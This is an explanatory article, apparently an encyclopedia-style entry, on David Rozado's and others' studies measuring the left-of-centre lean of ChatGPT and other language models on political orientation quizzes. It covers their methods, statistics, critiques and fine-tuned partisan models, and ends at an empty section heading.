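# David Rozado's studies of the political preferences of large language models

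## The first political tests of ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

David Rozado is an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he had published on the language of news media and on bias in word embeddings, the strings of numbers that software uses to represent the meaning of words. He began giving ChatGPT political quizzes within days of its release. He has since tested many other language models, and most of their answers have scored left of centre. Almost from the start, critics have disputed how much one can learn about a chatbot from a quiz score.

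### Models and quizzes

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write and answer questions. Training on raw text alone produces a base model, which does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train the base model further to answer users, producing a conversational model such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its model GPT-3.5 on them, meaning that it trained the model further on this smaller, chosen set. People then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score answers, and adjusted the first model until its answers scored well. Human judgement influences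 each of these steps and could give the model a political lean.

A political orientation test is a questionnaire that turns answers to political statements into a position on one or more scales. The best known in this research is the Political Compass, online since 2001. It has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Each answer moves the respondent along an economic axis from left to right or a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For example, agreeing that "the freer the market, the freer the people" counts towards the economic right, and agreeing that possession of marijuana for personal use should not be a crime counts towards the libertarian end. The website combines the answers and plots a point on a square whose axes run from −10 to 10, with left and libertarian as the negative ends. An LLM's position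 on the square describes its answers and does not imply that it holds beliefs.

### Four quizzes in December 2022

Rozado posted his first results on Substack on 5 December and wrote them up a week later for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, as *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (2022). He gave ChatGPT four quizzes: the Political Compass, the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Political Spectrum Quiz. Its answers were rated left-leaning on all four. They were against the death penalty and in favour of abortion rights, a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the rich. Other answers were that corporations exploit developing countries and that military funding should be reduced.

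That same week, a reporter for UnHerd, a British opinion site, retried the statement about free markets and free people. ChatGPT had answered "Disagree" when Rozado tested it, but it gave the reporter "Strongly disagree" and a justification. The Compass scores those answers differently, and the episode was an early sign that a single run captures only one of the answers a chatbot might give.

Later that month, about two weeks after the first round, Rozado repeated the quizzes. According to The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, he wrote in his newsletter that the answers had moved towards the centre on three of the four, and he suspected that OpenAI was moderating the system. His journal paper, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), reports the change on two of the four tests and calls it a mild oscillation.

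### Fifteen tests in January 2023

For the journal paper, published in *Social Sciences* on 2 March 2023, Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish. He typed each question into the chat window, often adding "please choose one of the following" before the permitted answers to push the model to take a stance. Researchers call such a prompt a forced choice. He then entered the replies into the online version of the test and recorded the result. He ran 14 of the tests on the 9 January version of ChatGPT. That version refused to answer some of the questions in the Pew quiz, so he used the 15 December version's answers for that quiz.

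Fourteen of the 15 tests scored ChatGPT's answers left of centre, and the Nolan Test placed them in the middle. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, lists each test's result.

| Test | Verdict on ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|
| Political Spectrum Quiz | Left-libertarian |
| Political Compass | Left-libertarian |
| 2006 Political Ideology Selector | Very liberal; Socialist Party |
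| Survey of Dictionary-Based Isms | Communal rationalism and egalitarianism |
| IDRlabs Ideologies Test | Progressivism and left-liberalism |
| Political Ideology Test | Liberal party |
| ISideWith 2023 | Democratic, Green, women's equality and Socialist parties |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | Progressive |
| IDRlabs Political Coordinates | Left-liberal |
| Eysenck Political Test | Left-liberal |
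| Political Bias Test | Left scientific and economic bias |
| IDRlabs Political Coordinates, in Spanish | Left-liberal |
| Nolan Test | Moderate |
| Pew Political Typology Quiz | Establishment liberal |
| 8 Values | Social, peaceful, liberal, progressive |

The 14 out of 15 results are not all independent evidence, because six of the tests come from one website, IDRlabs, and the Spanish test is a version of another on the list. Rozado acknowledged that political orientation tests may be unreliable and may fit views outside the mainstream poorly. He repeated some tests by hand and saw only mild variation, but OpenAI's usage limits kept him from doing so at scale. He did not check whether different wording would change the results. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a critique of such studies, lists his Political Compass result as about (−5, −5) and records no robustness tests (reruns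 with altered prompts) for his study.

The contrast between these scores and ChatGPT's description of itself troubled Rozado. When he asked about its political preferences, it mostly replied that it had none and only supplied neutral, factual information. It occasionally said that its training data might contain biases.

His remedy depended on a distinction he had already drawn in the *Reason* article. He wanted models to be accurate on empirical questions, which evidence can settle, and did not object to a flat statement that vaccines do not cause autism. He wanted neutrality on normative questions about what is desirable or right, such as abortion, immigration, the traditional family, constitutional monarchy, gender roles and the death penalty. On these, he thought a model should present balanced arguments for all legitimate viewpoints. If it favoured one, it should label its position a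 value judgement and give reasons for it. He allowed for "some justified exceptions" but did not name any.

The line between factual and moral questions is easier to draw for the death penalty than for many of the quiz items. One statement in the IDRlabs coordinates test is that free trade is better for third-world countries than development aid. Whether that is true depends partly on economic evidence and partly on what "better" means. Quiz scores combine such items with purely moral ones, so a left-of-centre total does not show how much of the lean comes from questions on which Rozado wants neutrality.

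Rozado could only speculate about the causes. In December he mainly suspected the training text, much of which probably comes from news media, universities and social media platforms, whose staff lean left according to the surveys and donation records he cites. He also noted the AI researcher Álvaro Barbero Jiménez's suggestion that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers may have been unrepresentative. In the 2023 paper, he added that the raters' instructions may have been slanted, and that OpenAI's filters or design decisions may have played a part. Testing the finished product cannot separate these explanations, because every stage of development affects its answers.

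In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado also tested OpenAI's content moderation system, a separate model that flags hateful text. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each of many demographic groups. The system flagged insults to women more readily than identical insults to men, and insults to liberals more readily than identical ones to conservatives. Group membership accounted for about 8% of the variation in hate scores between women and men, about 7% across the ideological groups and about 2% across the party groups. The system gave little protection to old or poor people, so the pattern did not follow a simple left-wing ranking of victims. These results concern the filter, not ChatGPT's own answers. The brief also introduced RightWingGPT, a model that Rozado had fine-tuned for less than $300 to give right-leaning answers.

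### Other teams in the same months

Hartmann and colleagues, at universities in Munich and Hamburg, reached a similar result with better-documented methods. They registered their methods in advance and used voting advice applications, websites that compare a voter's answers with the official positions of political parties. ChatGPT had to agree, disagree or stay neutral on the 38 statements of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the 30 of the Dutch StemWijzer. The team also gave it the 62 propositions of the Political Compass. The paper's headline figure of 630 statements includes repeats and rewordings of these 130.

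In Germany the answers matched the Greens best, at 72.4%, followed by the Socialists at 67.1%. The Conservatives reached 55.3% and the Nationalists 38.2%. The Dutch Greens also came first, at 47%. The team then repeated the German prompts, reversed their order, made them more polite, negated them and translated them into Spanish, and the Greens came first or joint first every time. Some answers still contradicted Green positions. ChatGPT rejected a general speed limit on motorways, which the Greens support, and backed asylum only for the politically persecuted, which they oppose.

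The team's screenshots run from 15 to 21 December 2022, about when Rozado thought ChatGPT was drifting towards the centre, but the answers still scored about (−7, −5) on the Compass. This is good evidence that his finding did not depend on American quizzes or one particular wording, though both studies forced ChatGPT to choose from set answers, which ordinary users seldom do.

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, tried to do without the Compass's scoring altogether. They collected three sets of answers to its 62 propositions: the model's default answers, its answers as an average Democrat and its answers as an average Republican. If the default answers track one party's and not the other's, the model has a lean, wherever the Compass would plot it. The team gathered 100 rounds in random question order, coded each answer from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly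 agree), averaged by question and fitted a line:

DefaultGPTᵢ = β₀ + β₁ · PoliticalGPTᵢ + εᵢ

Here *i* is the question, PoliticalGPT is the average answer in a party role and ε is the error. After standardisation, β₁ equals the correlation between the default answers and the role answers. The correlation was 0.96 for the Democrat and −0.12 for the Republican, and the Republican figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It was 0.97 for a Lula supporter in Brazil and 0.98 for a Labour supporter in Britain. The team also used 62 politically neutral questions as a placebo, and the default answers to these agreed strongly with those of both American roles.

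An obvious weakness of the design is that the model itself supplies the Democrat's and the Republican's answers. The critique *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reported worse problems. The team had tested text-davinci-003, an older model, instead of ChatGPT, and had asked for the model's own choice, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's in a single prompt. When Colin Fraser, another critic, swapped the order of the two parties, the model's "own" choices agreed with the Republican's most of the time. A correlation that depends on the order of the request is weak evidence, and this study adds the least to Rozado's case of these early studies.

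### The retest of May 2023

The most direct check on Rozado's work came from Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023), two researchers at the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan. In *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, they reran seven of his 15 tests on 13 May 2023, on a model version dated 1 March. They left out tests that produced mostly invalid responses (replies that match none of the permitted answers) or whose options were hard to tabulate. By then OpenAI had opened a programming interface, which let them automate what Rozado had done by hand. They ran each test 20 times and took the most frequent valid answer to each question. When answers tied, they took the more extreme one, which if anything would exaggerate a lean.

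The scores were much closer to the centre than Rozado's. On the IDRlabs coordinates test, the answers scored 2.8% right and 11.1% liberal, compared with about 30% left and 45% liberal in his study. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, they scored 16.9% left and 4.9% authoritarian, compared with 75% left and 30% libertarian. Only the Political Compass still showed a fairly clear lean, at 30.0% left and 48.2% libertarian. If those percentages are shares of each axis, the result is about (−3, −5), not far from Rozado's (−5, −5).

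Fujimoto and Takemoto suggest that the Compass result differed from the others because the Compass has no neutral option. On the coordinates test, which has one, the model chose "neither agree nor disagree" for most of the English questions. Some of the apparent change may therefore reflect a new tendency to pick the middle answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in Japanese the model mostly agreed or disagreed and still scored only 11.1% left and 8.3% liberal. The scores also varied with the role given in the prompt, rising to 33.3% left and 38.9% liberal when the Japanese prompt asked for answers from a Black person's standpoint.

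The two researchers conclude that OpenAI's updates may have reduced the bias, and they warn that later updates could bring it back. Their comparison cannot confirm that the updates were responsible, because both the model and the method changed between January and May. They used single answers from a chat window in January, but the most common of 20 answers from the programming interface in May. Testing the old model with the new method would have separated the effects of the two changes, but the 9 January version was no longer accessible by 15 May.

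Tests of a commercial product are hard to repeat when its maker keeps revising it. Rozado had put all his dialogues in a public archive, *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests* (2023), so anyone can score the old answers again, but nobody can ask the model that gave them a new question. Each result applies to the version tested at the time, and a different result from a later team does not by itself show that the earlier one was wrong. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) again reported left-libertarian scores for both GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4, but these were on the Political Compass, the one test where the lean had persisted in May 2023.

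## Eleven tests on 24 models: the 2024 study

Most of the evidence from 2023 came from OpenAI's models. To see whether other companies' models gave similar answers, Rozado automated his procedure and ran it on 24 conversational models between December 2023 and January 2024. He released a preprint in February, and *PLOS ONE* published the study on 31 July as *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024). The sample included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Grok from Elon Musk's X, and open models from Meta (the Llama 2 series), Mistral and Alibaba. He used a public leaderboard of chatbots to guide his selection and left out near-identical versions of the same model.

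Rozado had given ChatGPT ten of the eleven tests a year earlier, all but the British edition of the iSideWith party quiz. He picked most of the tests because they ranked high in Google's search results, and the Nolan Test and the Eysenck Political Test for their academic background.

### From question to score

To test a model on the Political Compass statement "the freer the market, the freer the people", for example, Rozado's script opened an empty chat so that earlier questions and answers could not influence the response. It sent the statement and its four allowed answers, with a randomly chosen neutral phrase before and after them. Rozado had 18 opening phrases and 28 closing ones, giving 504 possible pairs. A closing phrase such as "I select the answer:" pushes the model to choose.

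Models often replied in a sentence or two of their own, so the script passed each reply to gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to match it to one of the allowed answers. Researchers call this step stance detection. If the reply was a refusal or made no sense, the script counted it as invalid and asked again, up to 10 times. After that, it left the question blank, except in three tests that require an answer to every question. In those, it picked an answer at random, which happened only 105 times.

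Each of the 24 models took each of the 11 tests 10 times, for a total of 2,640 test runs, and Rozado averaged the results. The tests have 401 questions between them, so the script administered 96,240 questions.

The whole study depends on gpt-3.5-turbo reading the replies correctly. To check it, Rozado rated 119 replies from the conversational models himself and agreed with the software on 93% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so he also calculated Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

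κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rozado's kappa of 0.91 implies a chance agreement of about 22%, since (0.93 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.91. He was the only human rater, but the agreement was high enough to rule out misread replies as the source of the lean in conversational models.

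On average, 11% of the conversational models' replies were invalid. The rate was below 1% for one version of Gemini, but 31% for Claude Instant and 33% for GPT-4, mostly because these two often replied that they had no political preferences. Because the study retried questions after invalid replies, a model that declines four times and answers on the fifth attempt gets the same score as one that answers at once. GPT-4's scores therefore don't reflect its refusals, which a user who asks only once will often get.

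Rozado also reran the experiments without the closing phrase, allowing longer replies and making the models' word choice less random. The share of invalid replies from conversational models rose to 20%, but the models' scores hardly changed. The lean therefore did not depend on using that phrase to push the models to answer, though they still had to pick from a list.

### The scores

Seven of the tests place the respondent on one or more numerical scales. The averages for the 24 models were as follows.

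| Test | Scale | Mean | Standard deviation | Neutral point | Direction of lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | Economic | −3.69 | 1.74 | 0 | Left |
| Political Compass | Social | −4.19 | 1.63 | 0 | Libertarian |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | Left to right | −3.19 | 1.57 | 0 | Left |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | Culture war | −3.19 | 1.55 | 0 | Liberal |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | Foreign policy | −1.99 | 1.89 | 0 | Non-interventionist |
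| Political Coordinates | Left to right | −11.43 | 10.68 | 0 | Left |
| Political Coordinates | Libertarian to communitarian | −22.47 | 15.54 | 0 | Libertarian |
| Eysenck | Social democrat to conservative | −11.68 | 7.24 | 0 | Social democratic |
| Eysenck | Tender- to tough-minded | 35.61 | 19.07 | 0 | Tender-minded |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | Economic | 33.25 | 15.91 | 50 | Progressive |
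| World's Smallest Political Quiz | Personal | 70.79 | 22.17 | 50 | Progressive |
| Nolan | Personal | 57.35 | 8.53 | 50 | Slightly libertarian |
| Pew Typology | Right to left | 6.23 | about 1.15 | 5 | Left |

The Nolan Test's economic scale and the Spectrum Quiz's authoritarian-to-libertarian scale are missing because the models showed no significant lean on them. The neutral points of 50 and 5 follow from the published test statistics. Two other entries correct errors in the journal version. It gives the Eysenck tender-minded mean as 3.61, but the preprint gives 35.61, the only value that fits the other figures. It also gives a standard deviation of 5.09 for the Typology Quiz, which is far too large for the confidence interval beside it.

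The direction of the models' lean is much better established than its size, which varies a good deal with the test. The models average 37% of the way from the centre to the left edge on the Compass, but only 11% on the Coordinates test. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* had found a similar gap between the two tests in May 2023. *Only a Little to the Left*, a later study of 11 models and 88,110 responses, concluded that the Compass exaggerates the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5.

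The remaining four tests measure how much a respondent agrees with various parties or ideologies. On the American iSideWith quiz, the models agreed more with the Democrats and the Greens than with the Republicans and the Libertarians. On the British version, they agreed more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. On the 8 Values test, they scored higher for equality, internationalism, liberty and progress than for markets, nation, authority and tradition. On the Ideologies Test, their scores for the hard right differed from those for every other ideology, and their scores for progressivism differed from those for right-wing liberalism. Across the four tests, the party or ideology accounted for 79% to 89% of the variation in agreement scores.

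Individual models could differ from the average. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discussed the preprint in a *New York Times* essay, *How Chatbots became Political* (Mowshowitz, 2024). He noted that the Typology Quiz labelled one of Meta's models "Establishment Liberal" and another "Ambivalent Right".

### How strong is the statistical evidence?

For most of the numerical scales, Rozado used a one-sample t-test. It compares the distance between the average and the neutral point with the amount by which such an average would vary by chance. For the Compass's economic axis, the chance variation (the standard error) is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of models:

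1.74 / √24 = 0.355

The t-value is the distance from neutral in units of that error:

t = (−3.69 − 0) / 0.355 = −10.4

He reports −10.41, and the small difference comes from rounding. With 24 models, any value beyond 2.07 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. If such models had no lean on average, a result this extreme would occur by chance less than once in a billion samples. The effect size, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation, is about −2.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly 98% of such models would score left of centre.

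That calculation counts the 24 models as 24 independent pieces of evidence, which is probably too many. Several came from the same company. OpenHermes 2.5 is a fine-tuned Mistral model, and the sample included other Mistral models. Developers also train their models on overlapping web text.

Rozado raised another way the models could depend on one another. ChatGPT was the first of these systems to become popular, and other developers have trained their own models on its output, which could have passed on its political lean. He doubted that this fully explained the results, because every developer would have had to use enough of this data to determine their model's lean. But to the extent that it happened, his study counted ChatGPT's lean several times.

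These models did lean left on the Compass, although the one-in-a-billion figure should not be taken literally. If the 24 models amounted to only six independent groups, with the same average and spread, the standard error would rise to 0.71 and the t-value would shrink to −5.2, still well beyond the threshold of 2.57 for six observations. With four groups, the t-value would be −4.2 against a threshold of 3.18. The result would fall short of the threshold with three groups.

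Rozado found it noteworthy that models from so many organisations gave such similar results. If the organisations reached these results independently, the cause must be some widespread feature of the training text or of the industry's culture, but if they copied ChatGPT, the pattern comes largely from choices made at one company.

On the test, zero on each scale also counts as politically neutral. Random answers score close to zero, so the scoring is not lopsided. But this doesn't show where an average voter would score, and a model could score left of zero and still be close to the public of a particular country.

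### The Nolan Test and the meaning of a centrist score

The Nolan Test placed most of the models in the centre, as it had ChatGPT a year earlier. The models showed no significant lean on its economic scale. They averaged 57 on the personal scale, slightly to the libertarian side of 50, a result Rozado called borderline.

The World's Smallest Political Quiz also has an economic and a personal scale with a neutral point of 50. On this quiz, the same models averaged 33 on the economic scale and 71 on the personal scale, and most fell in the progressive region. The difference must therefore come from the questions or the scoring. Rozado could not explain it and called for more research into how valid and reliable such tests are. One exception in eleven tests only slightly weakens the claim that the models' answers lean left, but it shows how much a verdict on a single model can depend on the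 choice of test.

A centrist score is also ambiguous. On a test with ten questions, each scored from −10 to 10, a respondent who gives a mild answer to every question scores about zero, as does one who gives five extreme left-wing answers and five extreme right-wing ones. The two can be distinguished only by their individual answers. Rozado pointed this out to explain why base models, whose answers contradicted one another, and a model he had trained to be moderate both scored near the centre.

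### The base models

If developers' fine-tuning creates the lean, base models should not have it. Rozado gave the same tests to five of them, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. Their scores were close to the centre on most tests and hard to distinguish from those of a "fake model" that picked its answers at random.

This looks like evidence that models acquire their political lean after the first stage of training, and Mowshowitz read it that way. He wrote that base models start near the centre because their training text draws on the whole political spectrum, and that larger differences appear when companies fine-tune them.

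Rozado called the result "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". Base models continue a text and often do not answer the question. 42% of their replies were invalid, and the rate rose to 60% without the closing phrase. When he checked 110 replies by hand, his reading matched gpt-3.5-turbo's on only 56% of them, a kappa of 0.41. In many cases it was unclear which answer, if any, the base model had given.

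Errors of this kind pull a score towards the centre. If half of a model's recorded answers were effectively random, a true score of −4 would appear as about −2. If its answers barely depended on the questions, it would score near zero whatever its training text contained. The base models' answers may be largely random, which would explain why their results resemble random answering. A model could acquire a political lean from raw text that becomes measurable only after fine-tuning, even politically neutral fine-tuning, teaches it to respond.

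Later work has not settled the matter. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found a mild left lean when base models wrote freely. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew large samples from the training data of three open models and had other LLMs classify the documents. In the raw text for the first stage of training, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In the fine-tuning data, which they could examine only for OLMo 3, the ratios were about 4.5 and 6.3 to one, although political documents were rarer there.

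The team then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, and its positions correlated with those in its training text at about 0.9. This is better evidence than the quizzes that the lean begins in the raw text, but it is only a correlation. The four collections of raw text also closely resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's positions would match a collection it was not trained on almost as well as its own.

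*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that bias enters after the first stage of training. It tested seven pairs of base and conversational models from seven labs in the United States, France and China. However, it studied geopolitical bias, which may not have the same origin as a lean to the left. It also used multiple-choice questions, a format Rozado had struggled to use with base models. The two findings are compatible if raw text gives models a slight lean and fine-tuning strengthens it. In *Only a Little to the Left*, instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left than the others, which fits that account.

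### LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT

Rozado could not observe how companies fine-tune their models, but he could show what fine-tuning can do. He had begun in early 2023 with a prototype called RightWingGPT. In a post that Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes, he described it as roughly a mirror image of ChatGPT, so if one model were at (−5, −5) on the Compass, the other would be at (5, 5). According to his Manhattan Institute brief, he fine-tuned an OpenAI Davinci model on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer answers on political subjects. He used another model to reword the questions to enlarge the set. The prototype then scored right of centre on tests he had kept out of the training data.

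The prototype caught the attention of Steve McIntosh, a political philosopher and co-founder of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank. He and Rozado planned a chatbot that would answer every question three times, from the left, from the right and from an "integrating" position. Rozado told Fox News that they avoided "sources with deranged viewpoints" and wanted users to see several perspectives and make up their own minds.

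For the 2024 study, Rozado built the three models from gpt-3.5-turbo, training each with two passes through its data. The amounts below are in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

| Model | Main sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, Bill McKibben, Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, Roger Scruton, Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
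| DepolarizingGPT | Institute for Cultural Evolution, McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

All three sets also contained answers that gpt-3.5-turbo had been asked to write from the desired viewpoint. The model could evidently produce right-wing answers on request, so its usual lean reflected its defaults rather than a lack of ability. Mowshowitz puts the training cost of LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT at about $2,000.

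On the four tests with two-dimensional charts, RightWingGPT moved to the right, LeftWingGPT moved to the left, and DepolarizingGPT scored nearer the centre. The other seven tests gave similar results. A team at Brown University has since done much the same with other models and a different technique. According to *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (Brown University, 2024), the team showed each model a question with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and trained it to favour one side.

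DepolarizingGPT's score is the hardest of the three to interpret. In *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, Rozado and McIntosh wrote that its answers were meant to go beyond centrism and combine the values of both sides, and admitted that some failed to. A quiz cannot measure whether an answer does this. The idea of a depolarising answer also came from an organisation that has its own political philosophy and funded the study. According to Scimex's press release, *Who would AI vote for?*, McIntosh took part in discussions about the fine-tuning data but had no other role in the research.

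### Cause and intent

These experiments show that fine-tuning on a modest amount of chosen text can move a model's score in either direction, but they don't prove that fine-tuning gave commercial models their lean. Rozado used partisan text to make his models partisan, whereas companies mostly fine-tune theirs to be helpful and inoffensive. The lean in commercial models could also come from their raw training text.

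Rozado cautioned against reading his results as evidence that companies deliberately put political preferences into their models. He named the raters' instructions as a possible cause of the lean, as he had in 2023, and added prevailing cultural norms. A model trained to follow norms that are not explicitly political might extend them to political questions.

Grok is the most telling evidence that a developer can end up with a left-leaning model without wanting one. Musk had complained that ChatGPT was "woke" and offered Grok as an alternative, yet it too scored left of centre, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* pointed out. The Typology Quiz labelled Grok's "fun mode" a "Democratic Mainstay". Musk is unlikely to have wanted this result, though other companies may still have intended their models to lean left.

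## The objection to forced answers and the turn to open-ended text, 2024 to 2025

Rozado's quiz scores all came from making models pick an answer from a list, which people seldom ask a chatbot to do. In February 2024, the month of his preprint, Paul Röttger of Bocconi University and six colleagues argued in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that such scores are a poor guide to how models behave in real use. Rozado replied in the *PLOS ONE* version of his study and then began measuring text that models write freely.

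### Four experiments with the Political Compass

The team first reviewed 12 studies that had given the Compass to LLMs, including Rozado's. Ten of the 12 forced the models to choose, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. The team also criticized the other quizzes used in this research, noting that IDRlabs, the website behind the Political Coordinates Test, also offers a test that tells people which of seven Greek gods they resemble.

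In the first experiment, the team gave ten models the 62 Compass statements and the four allowed answers, but did not tell them to pick one. Two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 produced only one valid answer in a combined 248 replies. The three Llama 2 models chose an answer between 6.5% and 45% of the time, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so 76% of the time. Two researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them the model said it could not express an opinion, but only six were plain refusals. Sixty-three gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side.

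Those 22 would be hard to classify in any study. Röttger's team used software that looked for the exact wording of an allowed answer, while Rozado had an LLM judge which answer a reply amounted to. A one-sided argument could therefore count as invalid in Röttger's study but valid in Rozado's. This may partly explain why GPT-4 gave Röttger's team almost no valid answers, even under pressure, while two-thirds of its replies to Rozado were valid.

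The second experiment added four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still almost never chose an answer, while GPT-3.5 did so at least 81% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned terrible consequences. The choice of instruction can therefore determine which models a study can score. The published figures cover only how often each model complied, so they don't show whether a harsher instruction moves a model's answers left or right.

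The third experiment changed only the wording of the request. The team wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition", and tested them on the two models that had given the most valid answers. The following positions were furthest apart:

| Model | Request | Economic score | Social score |
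|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | How it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | To "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Its "perspective" on the statement | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Each gap is about three points on the chart, more than the Compass website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. With the word "perceives", GPT-3.5 scored less left-wing on economics but Mistral scored more left-wing, so no simple correction for wording would work. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

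Finally, the team removed the list of answers and asked the same two models to write texts such as blog posts and opinion pieces about each statement. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched the human readers on at least 99% of a sample of 200. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when choosing from the list but mostly disagreed when writing. The reverse never happened. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements were to the right, and most of those on social statements were towards the libertarian end.

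This is the most damaging result for the quizzes, but it does not test ordinary use either, because the prompts still told the models to take a clear stance. The figures describe only the answers that changed, so they do not show that the models' essays were right-wing overall. The one-way pattern suggests that the models were simply more likely to disagree when writing at length, and the political effect of that depends on how the Compass statements are worded.

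### Rozado's reply

Rozado did not find the variation in answers too worrying. He measured it by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores across its ten retakes of a test, divided by their mean:

CV = σ / μ × 100%

The median was 8.0% across all models and tests, and 6.7% for the conversational models alone, even though the script varied the phrases around each question. Rozado also objected to the spinning arrow metaphor in his critics' title, writing that it suggests randomness, whereas this arrow "consistently points in a similar direction" across retakes, models and tests. He called the complaint about forced choice "more valid", and said future research should look at open-ended answers.

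The 8% figure does not refute the result of the paraphrase experiment, since both findings can be true of the same model. Those phrases changed with every question, so each retake mixed many wordings, and their effects could largely cancel out. Röttger's team kept one wording for all 62 statements, which let any effect build up.

The coefficient also depends on where a scale puts its zero. If a model scores 33 on the economic scale of the World's Smallest Political Quiz, where 50 is neutral, a coefficient of 8% means a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. That is 16% of the model's 17-point distance from neutral, which is the distance that matters here.

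The evidence favors Rozado on the direction of the models' lean. Both models in the paraphrase experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, which would not happen if their answers were random. Saying that a model's quiz answers lean left is therefore much safer than giving its coordinates or ranking it against another model a point or two away. But a consistent lean on quizzes is not evidence of what a model writes when someone asks it to draft a speech.

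Rozado also responded to another objection, that LLMs tend to favour certain positions in a list, such as "Option A". He argued that the tests probably vary the order of their answers, and that random answers score close to the centre. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that always picks the first option isn't answering at random. On the Compass, it would strongly disagree with every statement, and its score would depend on how many statements lean left or right.

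### Models that decline to answer

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) treat avoiding a question as a result in its own right. They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues, asked models how far they agreed, and let them reply freely. Another LLM sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT 3.5 avoided 93% of the statements and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, avoided 55%. Versions the team had fine-tuned to lean left or right avoided between 0.4% and 13%.

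The team analysed the replies with item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates a trait of the test-taker and the properties of each question together. In its standard form, the model for avoidance is:

Pr(avoid statement i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements, βᵢ is the level of θ at which a model is equally likely to avoid or answer statement *i*, and αᵢ is how sharply that statement separates avoidant models from the rest. A second stage uses only the replies that express a view to place each model on a left-to-right scale. Both unmodified models landed between their left-wing and right-wing versions, and the team concluded that off-the-shelf LLMs are less ideological than earlier studies had claimed.

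The avoidance rates support that conclusion better than the left-to-right scores do. Only about 7% of ChatGPT's replies reached the second stage. The scores are weaker evidence because a model can fall between two deliberately partisan models and still be left of centre. The team calls its work a pilot, and it covered only two off-the-shelf models. Still, anyone who asked ChatGPT 3.5 outright for its politics would usually have got no answer, which a forced quiz conceals. When asked for ideas on housing policy, however, the model can write something slanted without stating a position of its own.

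### The European study

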